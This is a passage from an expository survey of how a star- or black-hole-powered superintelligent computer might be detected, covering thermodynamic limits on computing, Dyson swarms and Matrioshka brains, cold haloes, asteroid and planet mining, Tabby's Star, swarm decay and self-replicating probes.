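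Multiplying by the star's area gives (4/3)L/T⋆ for the entropy that arrives each second. For the panels, the same calculation gives (4/3)L/T for the entropy that leaves, which is larger because the panels are cooler than the star. Dividing the difference by k ln 2 gives r, the largest number of bits the machine can erase per second:

r = (4/3) × L/(kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T⋆).

The middle term is the star's power divided by the Landauer limit for one bit. The term in brackets is the Carnot efficiency, the largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work when it takes in heat at T⋆ and releases the rest at T. The factor of 4/3 means that an erasure uses on average only three-quarters of kT ln 2. This is consistent with the Landauer limit because some of the heat leaves at effective temperatures below T. A reversible computer could perform logical steps at a rate higher than r, but it could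 not erase the records of its errors faster than r.

At 300 K, a machine that used all the Sun's light could erase 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second. At 10 K it could erase 5.3 × 10⁴⁸, about 32 times as many. Most of the gain comes from erasing each bit with one-thirtieth of the energy, and the rest comes from the Carnot efficiency, which rises from 95 to 99.8 per cent. But the colder machine needs 30⁴, or 810,000, times the area to radiate the same heat. The table applies the two formulas to a Sun-powered machine at a range of operating temperatures.

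| Panel temperature (K) | Distance (au) | Total area (m²) | Bits erased per second | Bits per second per m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 6.8 × 10²¹ | 4.4 × 10⁴⁶ | 6.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 300 | 1.7 | 8.3 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ | 2.0 × 10²³ |
| 100 | 15 | 6.8 × 10²⁵ | 5.2 × 10⁴⁷ | 7.8 × 10²¹ |
| 30 | 172 | 8.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁴⁸ | 2.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 10 | 1,550 | 6.8 × 10²⁹ | 5.3 × 10⁴⁸ | 7.9 × 10¹⁸ |

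A computer powered by a star cannot cool below about 4 K, because light from other stars and the background radiation of space keep everything in our part of the galaxy at least that warm. Wright's earlier review, *Dyson Spheres* (2020), estimates that a computer powered by the Sun could perform about 10⁴⁹ operations a second near this temperature. That is only about 60 times the rate at 300 K, and the radiator would have to be almost infinitely large.

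Cooling helps this much only if the hardware works near the Landauer limit. NVIDIA's Rubin chip now uses 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation. If that figure were the same at every temperature, all the Sun's light could power about 10⁴⁰ operations a second at 300 K, and moving the chips far enough from the Sun to run at 10 K would add only 5 per cent.

A machine that exported its energy could be much cooler than one that used it for computing at the same distance from the star. According to *Dyson Spheres*, an ideal shell at 1 au that beamed its energy away by radio or laser would settle at about 160 K, with only 3 per cent of the starlight leaving as heat. A computing shell would settle at about 390 K, with all of the energy leaving as heat.

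### Why scarce material favours a hot swarm

Cold panels erase fewer bits per square metre, as the last column of the table shows. The power that a square metre can radiate rises as T⁴, and the energy needed for each erasure rises as T, so the rate of erasure per square metre rises roughly as T³. A panel at 300 K can erase about 26,000 times as many bits a second as one of the same size at 10 K. Builders with only a few panels should therefore put them close to the star, where the light is strong. Each panel would waste a larger share of its energy but receive much more.

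According to Wright's formula, the best distance for a single computing panel is only 1.8 times the star's radius. Around the Sun, a panel at that distance would reach about 4,300 K, which is above the melting point of tungsten, so in practice the builders would place it as close as their materials allowed.

As they added panels, the inner region would fill up and the panels would begin to shade one another. Joining them into a rigid shell would not solve this. *Dyson Spheres* calculates that a shell ten metres thick with the density of water would buckle under the star's gravity unless its material was about a billion times stiffer than the stiffest known. The panels therefore have to orbit separately, and unless they manoeuvre constantly, some will pass in front of others. If their combined area is A and their positions are random, they catch a fraction

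1 − e^(−τ), where τ = A/(4πR²),

of the light. With just enough area to cover the sphere once (τ = 1), they catch 63 per cent. Wright finds that a computing swarm does best at about 70 per cent of the distance at which the same panels would form a closed shell. There they could cover the sphere about twice over, and roughly 13 per cent of the starlight would still escape. An astronomer would see a star dimmed about equally at all visible wavelengths, with a strong glow in the infrared.

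Once a swarm catches most of the light, its builders can increase the computing rate r only by spreading the panels farther out so that they run colder. For a machine much cooler than its star, r is proportional to the square root of the swarm's radius R, and therefore to the fourth root of its area. If mass is proportional to area, doubling the mass raises the computing rate by only about 19 per cent, and it takes 16 times the mass to double the rate. Wright expects builders to stop long before they reach 10 K. He concludes that the waste heat of large structures is likely to appear in the mid-infrared or near-infrared, and perhaps in visible light.

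### Matrioshka brains

Bradbury's Matrioshka brain, named after nested Russian dolls, would use the same starlight several times. A hot inner swarm would compute with the star's light, and a cooler swarm around it would run on the inner swarm's waste heat. More swarms would surround these, each cooler than the last, with the outermost barely warmer than the space around it. Many later writers have assumed that a star-sized computer would take this form.

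Wright shows that the extra layers add nothing if every layer works at the Landauer limit. Let the inner layer have temperature T₁ and the outer layer T₂, and write C for 4L/(3k ln 2). The two computing rates are

r₁ = C(1/T₁ − 1/T⋆) and r₂ = C(1/T₂ − 1/T₁).

Adding the two layers' rates cancels the terms in 1/T₁ and leaves C(1/T₂ − 1/T⋆), which is exactly the rate the outer layer would achieve alone. For example, an inner layer at 1,000 K around the Sun could erase 4.4 × 10⁴⁶ bits a second, and an outer layer at 300 K could use the inner layer's waste heat to erase another 1.24 × 10⁴⁷. Their total of 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ matches the table's figure for a single layer at 300 K. The inner layer does work that the outer one could have done, so building both takes more construction without increasing the total.

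Less efficient engines make nesting worse. Heat flows at a useful speed only across a temperature difference, so engines running at maximum power fall short of the Carnot efficiency. A standard formula gives their efficiency as one minus the square root of the ratio of the cold temperature to the hot one. With such engines, the layers at 1,000 and 300 K would together erase about a fifth fewer bits than the 300 K layer alone, because each conversion of heat into work generates entropy, which leaves less capacity to remove the entropy from erasing bits.

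The result is different for hardware that works far above the Landauer limit. If each operation uses the same energy at any temperature, the computing rate depends on the total work the machine can extract, and nested layers can extract more than a single layer. Suppose one layer turns starlight into electricity and uses it to run chips at 1,000 K. The chips' waste heat is still much hotter than space, so the next layer can turn part of it back into electricity. Wright calculates that five layers, at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 K, could together do work at 3.56 times the star's luminosity. Energy is still conserved, because successive layers reuse the same energy and the power leaving the outermost layer still equals the star's luminosity.

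Most of this gain comes from the inner layers. By the same formula, the three layers down to 100 K provide 2.2 times the star's luminosity. Adding the two colder layers raises the total by about 60 per cent but takes 10,000 times the area. A machine with chips like today's would have a good reason to build a few nested layers, if its electronics could survive in the hot ones, but that reason would disappear as its hardware approached the Landauer limit.

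### The case for cold computing

Garrett instead suggests that mature civilisations would put their computers far from their stars, where panels would cool to between about 5 and 28 K without refrigeration. He calls such a swarm a Slysh halo, after V. I. Slysh, who argued in 1985 that builders would prefer cold Dyson spheres because of their higher Carnot efficiency. A halo would intercept only a tiny fraction of the starlight, so the star would look normal. Around the Sun, the halo would lie between roughly 100 and 3,000 au. Around an M dwarf, one of the small, dim red stars that make up about three-quarters of the stars near us, it could fit within a few tens of au.

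Garrett's distances are shorter than Wright's for the same temperature, because separate objects can also radiate back towards the star. A small ball that radiates in all directions would cool to 12 K at about 540 au from the Sun, whereas a closed shell would have to be twice as far out.

His main reason for going there is that erasing a bit takes less energy in the cold. He also points out that some materials become superconducting when cold enough, meaning they carry current without resistance. In unshaded space around the Sun, this would happen without refrigeration beyond about 9 au for the best-known high-temperature superconductors and beyond about 900 au for niobium. Superconducting wires could save energy even in a computer operating far above the Landauer limit, but the 9 au figure suggests that much of this benefit would not require a temperature near 10 K.

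At 550 au, a square metre receives only about 0.005 watts of sunlight. A flat panel that absorbs all the light on one face and radiates from both settles at the temperature where it emits as much power as it absorbs, so weaker light makes the panel colder. If the computer runs at that temperature, the panel area needed to collect its power equals the area needed to radiate its heat, at any distance from the star.

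An ideal panel needs about 0.001 square metres for each watt at 300 K, 11 at 30 K and 425 at 12 K, by the formula given earlier for radiators in orbit. To radiate humanity's present energy use at 12 K, a panel would need about 17 times Earth's surface area.

To estimate the mass, Garrett assumes a film weighing 5 grams per square metre, about a sixteenth as much as office paper. Existing solar-sail membranes weigh between 1 and 10 grams per square metre. The table gives his results for panels at 12 K.

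| Power released as heat (W) | Example | Mass of film (kg) | Comparable mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10¹³ | Humanity's energy use | 4 × 10¹³ | 0.2 of Halley's comet |
| 7 × 10¹⁹ | Detectable from 33 light-years in existing surveys | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 0.2 of the dwarf planet Ceres |
| 3.8 × 10²² | One ten-thousandth of the Sun's output | 8 × 10²² | 1.3 times the present Kuiper belt |
| 5.7 × 10²³ | All the light of a faint M dwarf | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.2 of Earth |
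| 3.8 × 10²⁶ | All the light of the Sun | 8 × 10²⁶ | 0.4 of Jupiter |

The Kuiper belt is the ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune. Garrett proposes to take the material from small bodies like these. They already orbit in the cold region, and their gravity is so weak that lifting matter off them takes little energy. This looks feasible for the smaller haloes. He also considers it feasible for haloes powered by up to one ten-thousandth of the Sun's output, but by his own table, a halo at that limit would take more material than the entire present Kuiper belt contains. Building larger ones would require dismantling planets.

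Whether 5 grams is realistic depends on what the film has to carry. A square metre at 12 K handles only about 0.002 watts, so its wiring and solar cells could be very thin, but it also needs processors, memory, communications and steering. Garrett accepts that supporting structures would add weight. Even at 100 grams per square metre, the halo in the second row would need only a few times the mass of Ceres. Making the film thinner could not save much. *Dyson Spheres* calculates that sunlight would push a film lighter than about 0.8 grams per square metre away from the Sun, overcoming gravity.

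Lacki (2016), in *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, extends the argument for cold machines to a whole galaxy. He proposes a "blackbox", a galaxy full of artificial dust that is opaque to its own heat and only about a degree warmer than the background radiation. He reasons that every erased bit creates entropy, so a society trying to compute as much as possible would produce as much entropy as possible from its starlight. Natural dust already does this fairly well by absorbing starlight and re-emitting it at around 20 K.

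Lacki's calculations also suggest a way to reduce the mass. A sphere of habitats around a Sun-like star, with walls as heavy as those of a building, would have about 60 times the mass of Earth. Around a red giant several hundred times as bright, the sphere could have as much mass as the star. But computers do not need walls, and they can radiate long-wavelength heat without a solid surface. A straight wire half a wavelength long absorbs and emits radiation over an area much wider than the wire. At a wavelength of 1 millimetre, a good antenna half a millimetre long absorbs over about 0.04 square millimetres, which is hundreds of times the area of its shadow. Lacki estimates that such wires could absorb as much radiation as ordinary dust grains while having a thousandth of their mass. He found no galaxy of this kind in the *Planck* satellite's catalogue of microwave sources.

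### Cold machines are larger, not fainter

Garrett points out that a machine's total emission depends only on the power it uses, so a machine at 10 K emits as much as a hotter one using the same power. The colder machine spreads that power over a larger surface and longer wavelengths. At 10 K the emission peaks near 290 micrometres, at the edge of the submillimetre band between infrared and radio. At 0.87 millimetres, a wavelength radio astronomers often use, a 10 K halo would look fourteen times brighter than a 30 K halo with the same power. An infrared search limited to objects between 100 and 600 K, as most have been, would miss the 10 K halo.

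This comparison holds the power fixed. If the amount of computing is fixed instead, running the machine at 10 K cuts its power, and therefore its total emission, about thirtyfold. A cold machine emits as much as a warm one only if the saved power is used for more computing. A system that valued every further computation would use it that way, but one with a single theorem to prove might not.

### Whether material or energy is scarce

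Garrett accepts the formula for r but disagrees with Wright about whether a builder would run short of mass or energy. Wright's small, hot swarm gives the most computing per kilogram, while Garrett's large, cold one gives the most per joule.

Suppose the builders have film with the mass of Ceres, about 9 × 10²⁰ kilograms. At 5 grams per square metre, it covers 1.8 × 10²³ square metres. As a cold halo at 12 K, the film could radiate 4 × 10²⁰ watts and erase about 5 × 10⁴² bits a second. As a closed shell at 0.8 au, it would catch all of the Sun's light, heat up to 440 K, and erase about 1.1 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second. The shell does more than 20,000 times as much computing as the halo with the same film, but only one-fortieth as much per joule.

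The builders in this example have little apparent reason to save energy. The cold halo uses about a millionth of the Sun's light and lets the rest escape. The escaping light cannot be stored, so using less now brings no later benefit. Garrett argues that for a long-lived civilisation the energy saved would eventually make construction worthwhile. This is persuasive for a machine that runs on a finite store of fuel, and for a swarm that already catches nearly all of its star's light and can get more computing only by becoming colder. It is much less persuasive for a sparse halo around an ordinary star, which is the object he proposes to look for.

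The comparison also overstates how much more material the cold design needs, because it counts only the film and not the processors. A panel at 300 K has to erase 2 × 10²³ bits a second on every square metre. If each of the 80 billion transistors on an H100 chip erased a bit a billion times a second, the panel would need about 2,500 chips per square metre, whereas a panel at 10 K would need a tenth of one. If each chip contained 1.5 grams of silicon, the hot panel would carry nearly 4 kilograms of processors per square metre, and the film would add little to its mass. Per unit of computing, the cold design would then need about 35 times as much material as the hot one, instead of 26,000 times. Hardware near the Landauer limit would probably have to run more slowly than this, so both designs would need more processors and the gap would narrow further.

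Builders might also choose a cold location because the small bodies are already there and heat and radiation would damage the panels less. But light takes more than six days to cross a halo with a radius of 550 au, which would be a serious disadvantage for a single, tightly connected mind. Garrett calls his argument "a suggestion rather than a theorem" and says nobody can settle in advance which resource a real civilisation would lack. He also notes that a civilisation might prefer fast computing at higher temperatures, or wait for a colder universe.

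Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021) describes a proposal by Greg Laughlin, Fred Adams and colleagues for a computer made of dust that a dying giant star blows out. The star would supply the energy and the raw material, and would also carry the material into place. The best design has a radius of about 220 au, a temperature of 150 to 200 K and roughly the mass of Earth, and could process up to 3 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second. The outflow would carry the computer away, so the machine would have to rebuild itself about every 300 years, and the star would remain suitable for only about 10,000 years. The design suggests that the need to exchange signals between its parts can keep a machine much warmer than 10 K, even where material is easy to obtain.

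### Black holes as power sources

A machine that needed more power than its star could supply might move to a black hole. Matter drawn towards a black hole forms a disk, heats up and shines before it falls in. Curtis and colleagues consider black holes of between a million and a billion solar masses, which lie at the centres of galaxies. When matter falls into them rapidly, their disks radiate between 10³⁷ and 10⁴⁰ watts, at least 26 billion times the Sun's output.

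A black hole of a given mass can steadily radiate at most its Eddington luminosity, at which the outward pressure of light balances the inward pull of gravity. Curtis and colleagues estimate that panels around a black hole of a million solar masses shining at this limit would have to be about 3 light-years away to stay at 300 K. The black hole at the centre of our galaxy is feeding at less than a millionth of its limit, so panels at the same temperature could orbit within about 100 au. That would take far less material, but the available power would be only a few thousand times that of the Sun. A builder would again have to trade material against energy, and one short of panels would put them as close to the disk as they could survive.

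The machine would find it harder to survive around a black hole than around a star. Ultraviolet light, X-rays and fast winds from the disk would wear the panels away completely in less than a million years, so the machine would have to keep repairing them. Dust farther out would block the light and collide with the panels. Tens of thousands of stars might also orbit nearby, some likely to explode. Curtis and colleagues suggest that a capable machine could steer these stars into the black hole when it needed more power.

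Most of the heat would still have to escape. *A Dyson Sphere around a black hole* (2021) models a much smaller black hole, of five solar masses, and finds that the waste heat could be detectable at wavelengths from the ultraviolet to the mid-infrared, depending on the structure's temperature. It also notes that if a structure blocked 90 per cent of a disk's light, astronomers would think the black hole was taking in matter at a tenth of its true rate.

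A black hole could also take in waste heat. *Type III Dyson Sphere of Highly Advanced Civilizations* (2011) proposes using mirrors to collect light from the disk around a black hole and sending waste energy towards the hole. The heat would have to get past the disk, which is far hotter than any computer. *Life under a black sun* (2016) considers a black hole with no disk, which avoids this problem. A shell around the hole would absorb the faint background radiation from outside and release its waste heat inwards, so it would not need a star. But the shell would produce very little power for its size. At a background temperature of 2.7 K, the paper's formula gives at most about 4 × 10¹⁵ watts for a hole of four million solar masses, about 200 times humanity's energy use and a hundred-billionth of the Sun's output.

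## Mining, large structures and expansion between stars

The argument's third premise is that building a superintelligence takes materials, and that removing them changes the place they came from. Moving large amounts of matter leaves traces, but a distant observer would have to recognise them as the work of machines. Mining changes what remains of an asteroid belt or a planet. A finished structure can block starlight, and its wreckage may remain long after it breaks apart.

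### Mining asteroids

Asteroids are an obvious source of metal because many have plenty of iron and nickel within reach, while most of Earth's sank towards the core when the planet was molten. Forgan and Elvis (2011), in *Extrasolar Asteroid Mining as Forensic Evidence for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, worked out how mining might alter a debris disc, the belt of rock, ice and dust left around a star after its planets form. Astronomers detect these discs by the dust's infrared glow.

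One possible sign of mining is a disc around a star that contains less iron, nickel and platinum than the star's composition suggests. But astronomers infer a disc's contents from its light, and different mixtures of minerals can produce the same spectrum. Natural processes can also remove a familiar signal. For example, silicate dust usually glows strongly at a wavelength of 10 micrometres, but heating can turn the grains into crystals that lack this feature.

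Mining could also change the sizes of the debris. Collisions in a disc grind large bodies into small ones until the number of pieces of size a is roughly proportional to a^(−3.5), so grains half as wide are about eleven times as common. Miners who broke up large asteroids would add dust, but in the disc of the star Vega, starlight blows away grains smaller than about 4 micrometres within 100 to 1,000 years. People mine about a billion tonnes of iron a year on Earth. At that rate, the iron in one asteroid 100 kilometres across would last about 100,000 years, so the finest dust would disappear long before it could build up.

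Faster mining would leave a clearer trace. If the rate grew by 3 per cent a year, it would rise a hundredfold in about 156 years, and Forgan and Elvis calculate that dust from mining on that scale might become noticeable. Robots that built more robots could reach that rate sooner. But careful miners would collect their dust, because it clogs machinery and may contain valuable material. A very efficient operation could therefore be harder to detect than a wasteful one.

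Drilling would also heat the debris. Hot dust cools within minutes, causing a flicker far too faint for the instruments of 2011 to detect. Melted rock can leave glassy grains that last longer, but high-speed collisions between asteroids produce the same kind of glass. Forgan and Elvis conclude that a natural process could explain any one of these signs, and that finding several in one system would justify a closer look but would not prove that mining had occurred.

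A debris disc typically lasts tens of millions of years, while Earth took 4.5 billion years to produce a species that could mine asteroids. Miners in a bright young disc would therefore probably have come from another star. A civilisation that evolved locally would be more likely to live in an old system with too little dust for astronomers to study.

Spacecraft can look for better evidence within the solar system. *Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey* (2022) proposes searching asteroids and planets for the shapes of old excavations, unexplained heat that might come from working factories, and rocks with unusual chemistry. A clear image of a mine could be much less ambiguous than a shortage of iron in a distant cloud of dust, because shape can reveal deliberate work, as it does when archaeologists identify a worked flint.

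### Taking a planet apart

A structure around a star might need more material than miners could conveniently get from asteroids. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, describe how machines could turn Mercury into a Dyson swarm. Mercury is close to the Sun, has fairly weak gravity and is about 70 per cent metal. Taking it apart completely would require 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, as much as the Sun puts out in about 80 minutes. The scheme gets this energy by using each batch of solar collectors to help launch the next. It assumes full automation, and that:

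- one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury provides the initial power
- collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch to the machines on the planet
- a tenth of the delivered power lifts material into space, at about 9 million joules per kilogram
- turning this material into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years
- half of Mercury's material is suitable for making collectors.

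At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square kilometre receives about 9 gigawatts of sunlight. The machines would get 3 gigawatts of this and use 0.3 gigawatts for lifting, enough to launch 33 kilograms a second. In five years they would launch about 5 billion kilograms. Armstrong and Sandberg allow 3.9 kilograms per square metre of collector, so this would be enough for roughly 670 square kilometres. Each of those square kilometres could then support the launch of hundreds more. After six such rounds, the collectors would cover more than the 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres needed to surround the Sun at that distance.

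Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the machines would finish in 31 years, removing most of the planet in the last four. They argue that the exact assumptions matter little because the growth is exponential. If each square kilometre could support only 67 more, the work would take about 16 years longer by the same simple calculation.

Heat is a more serious problem. Armstrong and Sandberg mention that the planet's core might need cooling but do not calculate how hot the surface would get. The pseudonymous blogger thequantummilkman, in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, points out that if the Sun's entire output reached Mercury and turned into heat, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 K to radiate it away. The launching machines would melt at a far lower temperature.

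The table applies the radiation law to Mercury's present surface area. The fourth column uses the blogger's generous assumption that the machines release only as much heat as the energy they use for lifting. The last column uses nine times as much heat, which is closer to Armstrong and Sandberg's figures.

| Surface temperature (K) | Effect on materials | Heat radiated (W) | Years if half the power becomes heat | Years if nine-tenths does |
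|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Most rock and iron stay solid | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 13,000 | 120,000 |
| 2,000 | Rock and iron melt | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 840 | 7,600 |
| 3,000 | Rock and iron boil | 3 × 10²⁰ | 170 | 1,500 |
| 4,000 | The most heat-resistant known material melts | 1 × 10²¹ | 53 | 470 |

Taking Mercury apart would therefore take from about 50 years to more than 100,000, depending on how much heat the machines gave off and could withstand. Even the longest of these times is very short compared with the life of a star, so the heat limit rules out the 31-year timetable but not dismantling a planet.

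Builders could also avoid the problem by using less material. At Garrett's 5 grams per square metre, the film for a shell at Mercury's distance from the Sun would weigh 2 × 10²⁰ kilograms, less than a thousandth of Mercury's mass. The asteroid belt contains about ten times that much material. thequantummilkman notes that machines scattered among the asteroids could also shed heat more easily than machines crowded onto one planet.

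Astronomers might find no sign that a planet had been dismantled. Planetary systems differ widely, so someone observing one for the first time couldn't tell that it used to have another planet. The planet might glow red-hot while it was being dismantled, but young planets also glow red-hot after large collisions. The swarm built from the material would probably be much easier to detect than the loss of the planet.

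### Structures that cross a star

A finished structure can be detected when it passes in front of its star. Astronomers have found thousands of planets by looking for the slight, regular dimming that occurs when a planet crosses its star, an event called a transit. To a distant observer, Jupiter would block about 1 per cent of the Sun's light. In 2005 the French astronomer Luc Arnold calculated how the dimming would differ if an artificial object the size of a planet, such as a triangular sheet, crossed instead.

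The difference shows mainly at the start and end of the transit, because the object's shape hardly matters once all of it is in front of the star. A round planet covers the edge of the star in a predictable way, while a triangle that enters point first covers it slowly at first and then faster. Arnold found that sufficiently precise measurements could distinguish a triangle or a set of slats from an ordinary planet, but a planet with rings might look like some of these shapes. Several objects crossing in a deliberate pattern would be easier to recognise, and he suggested that somebody might build them as a signal.

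Most structures would never pass in front of their star as seen from Earth. If a small object orbited a Sun-like star at Earth's distance from the Sun, only about one in 215 randomly placed observers would ever see it cross the star, and then for about 13 hours a year. A dense swarm would block light in every direction, but if it consisted of vast numbers of small panels, their crossings would blur together, and astronomers would see a star that was constantly fainter than expected, without distinct dips in brightness.

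### Tabby's Star

The best-known candidate for a transiting structure orbits KIC 8462852, a star about 1,500 light-years away. It is usually called Tabby's Star, after Tabetha Boyajian, who led the team that described it. Between 2009 and 2013, NASA's *Kepler* telescope recorded irregular dips in the star's light, the deepest of about 22 per cent. A planet the size of Jupiter would block only 0.4 per cent. To block 22 per cent, an opaque disc would need to be about seven times as wide as Jupiter, which is larger than any planet.

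The dips had no regular period and differed in shape. Wright and others suggested that a swarm of large artificial objects could produce such a pattern, but said this should be considered only after natural explanations. Possible natural causes included comets, fragments of a broken planet and changes in the star itself.

Astronomers could test these ideas by comparing the depth of a dip in different colours. A solid panel much larger than the wavelength of light blocks red and blue equally. Very fine dust lets more red light through, because grains much smaller than a wavelength scatter and absorb light of that wavelength weakly. A dip caused by opaque objects should therefore be almost equally deep in every colour, while one caused by fine dust should be deeper in blue.

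*Kepler* could not perform this test because it measured the star's brightness in a single broad band. Boyajian and her colleagues arranged for ground-based telescopes to keep watching the star, and in May 2017 it began to dim again. They recorded four main dips of 1 to 2.5 per cent, all deeper in blue light than in red. Opaque objects could not cause that difference, so much of the material had to be dust with grains well under a micrometre across. In the same year, Huan Meng and colleagues reported that a slower fading of the star was also weaker in the infrared than in the ultraviolet, as expected if dust caused it.

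These results make a swarm of solid panels a poor explanation for the 2017 dips. Nobody measured the colour of the much deeper dips that *Kepler* recorded, so the results are weaker evidence about those, although it would be odd for one star to have two unrelated causes of irregular dimming. Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, adds that radio and optical searches for signals from the star found nothing.

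The origin of the dust is still uncertain. Starlight quickly removes such small grains, so something must replace them. Comets or a disintegrating moon could replace them, as could, in principle, the mining that Forgan and Elvis describe. But treating unexplained dust as a sign of mining would be the "aliens of the gaps" reasoning that Wright and colleagues warn against. Tabby's Star is more useful for showing that testing a specific prediction, equal dimming in every colour, can rule out one kind of artificial structure.

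### What happens to an abandoned swarm

Searches for large structures could also benefit from ruins, which might remain long after their builders had gone. If a swarm worked for 10,000 years and then drifted intact for a billion, astronomers would be 100,000 times more likely to find it after it had stopped working than before.

Lacki calculated in 2025 that an untended swarm would usually destroy itself much sooner. Each time a panel goes round the star it passes through the paths of many others, and its chance of hitting one is roughly equal to the covering fraction, the share of the star's light that the swarm intercepts. If the orbital period is P and the covering fraction is f, the typical time before a collision is therefore about

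t ≈ P/f.

At Earth's distance from the Sun, a swarm that caught half the light would begin to collide within about two years, while one that caught a millionth would last about a million years. The swarms easiest to detect are therefore usually the first to break up.

Panels on different orbits at that distance can collide at 30 kilometres a second. At this speed each kilogram carries about a hundred times the energy of the same mass of TNT, so one collision produces a cloud of fragments that can destroy other panels. Further collisions grind the wreckage to dust, and starlight pushes the smallest grains out of the system. For a while the star might resemble one with a natural debris disc.

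Builders could delay the first collision by arranging the orbits so that none of them crossed. But Lacki found that the gravity of planets or a companion star could make the orbits cross within millions of years, and uneven heating by starlight also pushes objects off course. Only continual steering would prevent this, so collisions would become a risk once the steering stopped. Curtis and colleagues suggest that small panels could steer without fuel, using the pressure of starlight and of the radiation from their own radiators, so the task may not be difficult for a working superintelligence.

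A very cold and sparse swarm might survive much longer. At 550 astronomical units from the Sun, within Garrett's range for a cold computer, one orbit takes about 13,000 years. With a covering fraction of one millionth, the formula gives 13 billion years before a typical panel hits another. Other forces would probably disturb the panels first. Collisions threaten this kind of ruin least, but it would also be one of the hardest to see.

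Remains on the surface of a planet or asteroid are safe from these collisions, though not from weather and geology. Vidal and colleagues cite a study which concluded that geologists would be unlikely to find artefacts of an earlier industrial civilisation on Earth if they were more than about 4 million years old. An old mine on an airless asteroid could last longer. Around stars, however, astronomers should mostly expect to find either large structures that still maintain themselves or none at all.

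### Machines that copy themselves

A superintelligence could affect a much larger region of space by sending out machines that built copies of themselves. The mathematician John von Neumann studied the logic of self-copying machines, and later writers applied it to spacecraft. A probe would land on an asteroid around another star, mine it, build a factory and launch more probes. The builder would need to supply only the first few probes, since the rest would be made using material and energy at each destination.

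Armstrong and Sandberg argue that self-copying machines must be possible because nature already has them. A one-gram acorn contains what it needs to grow into an oak that makes more acorns. They assume that advanced engineers could make a 30-gram machine that could start a new industrial base, but they also consider a 500-tonne design from 1980 that takes 500 years to copy itself. If the number of these slower machines doubled every 500 years, one would become 2.5 × 10¹¹, about one for each star in the galaxy, in 19,000 years. Travelling to those stars would take much longer.

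A probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in about a million years. Vidal and colleagues calculate that a single traveller at that speed could have crossed it 4,500 times since Earth formed. Slower probes need little energy. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) calculates that a 10-kilogram probe moving at a hundredth of the speed of light carries 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which is what a one-gigawatt data centre uses in half a day. The launcher would need more energy than that because no launcher is perfectly efficient.

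Sending probes to other galaxies would require far more energy, but collecting it might not take long. Armstrong and Sandberg consider sending two fusion-powered probes at 80 per cent of the speed of light to each of 760 million galaxies. Each probe would carry a 30-gram self-copying machine and weigh about 15 tonnes at launch, mostly because of the fuel it needs to slow down. A Dyson swarm around the Sun could launch them all with six hours of its output. If each self-copying machine weighed 500 tonnes, the launches would require 11,400 years of output. Armstrong and Sandberg say they are least sure of their assumptions about the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust between galaxies. Dust matters because a probe at these speeds might not survive hitting a small grain.

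Copying increases the total footprint without making each copy easier to see. Ivliev imagines a slow programme in which each probe produces two or three more, creating between a million and a billion installations within a few million years. If a billion installations each used a megawatt, they would use 10¹⁵ watts in total, about 50 times as much as humanity. But each would be a small computing site beside a star 10²⁰ times as powerful, and a distant observer would notice it only if it also grew large, for example by surrounding its star.

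An observer in one of the visited systems would have a better chance of detecting the probes. Ivliev, an independent researcher, argues that even quiet probes should have reached the solar system if any old civilisation nearby had been able to send them, so their absence is evidence that no such civilisation existed. This assumes that somebody would have found the probes. Vidal and colleagues call similar reasoning by earlier writers flawed, because people have barely begun to search the solar system or Earth for artefacts. A dormant 10-kilogram object on one of the asteroid belt's millions of bodies could easily have escaped notice.

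### Why fast expansion gives little warning

Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched 2 billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us by now from 2.6 million galaxies. Probes launched 5 billion years ago at 99 per cent of the speed of light could have reached us from 388 million. If such expansion were common, an observer on Earth might therefore expect to see large regions of altered galaxies. The probes' speed determines how long these regions would be visible before the probes arrived.

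Suppose an expansion begins at distance D and its front travels at speed s. Light from the beginning takes D/c to arrive, where c is the speed of light, and the front takes D/s. The observer's warning is the difference:

warning = D/s − D/c.

The table uses a distance of 100 million light-years and ignores the expansion of the universe. The last column gives the share of space, within the sphere reached by light from the start of the machines' expansion, that the machines have not yet reached. This share is 1 − (s/c)³. Only observers there can see the machines' expansion while still outside it.

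| Speed of the front | Time until it arrives (million years) | Warning (million years) | Share where observers can see it coming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 1,000 | 900 | 99.9% |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 88% |
| 80% | 125 | 25 | 49% |
| 99% | 101 | 1 | 3% |

If machines spreading between stars prevent new civilisations from arising wherever they settle, nearly all observers will be in places the machines have not reached. Many of these observers could see a slow expansion, but almost none could see one moving at nearly the speed of light. Seeing no sign of such machines is therefore good evidence against slow, visible expansion nearby, but much weaker evidence against very fast expansion.

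*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, a 2021 paper by the economist Robin Hanson and three colleagues, models "loud" civilisations, which expand at a common speed, visibly change the space they occupy and stop others from developing there. The model has three parameters. The first is how steeply the chance of such a civilisation appearing rises with time, which depends on how many very unlikely steps evolution has to complete. The second is how often loud civilisations appear overall, which Hanson and colleagues estimate by assuming that humanity's date of appearance is typical of the dates at which they begin. The third is how fast they expand. Hanson and colleagues estimate this from the absence of visible expanding regions, which suggests a high speed.

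With these inputs, they estimate that loud civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, and that humanity or its descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. They set the speed of expansion using the empty sky, which would look just as empty if there were no loud civilisations, so it cannot also count as evidence for the model.

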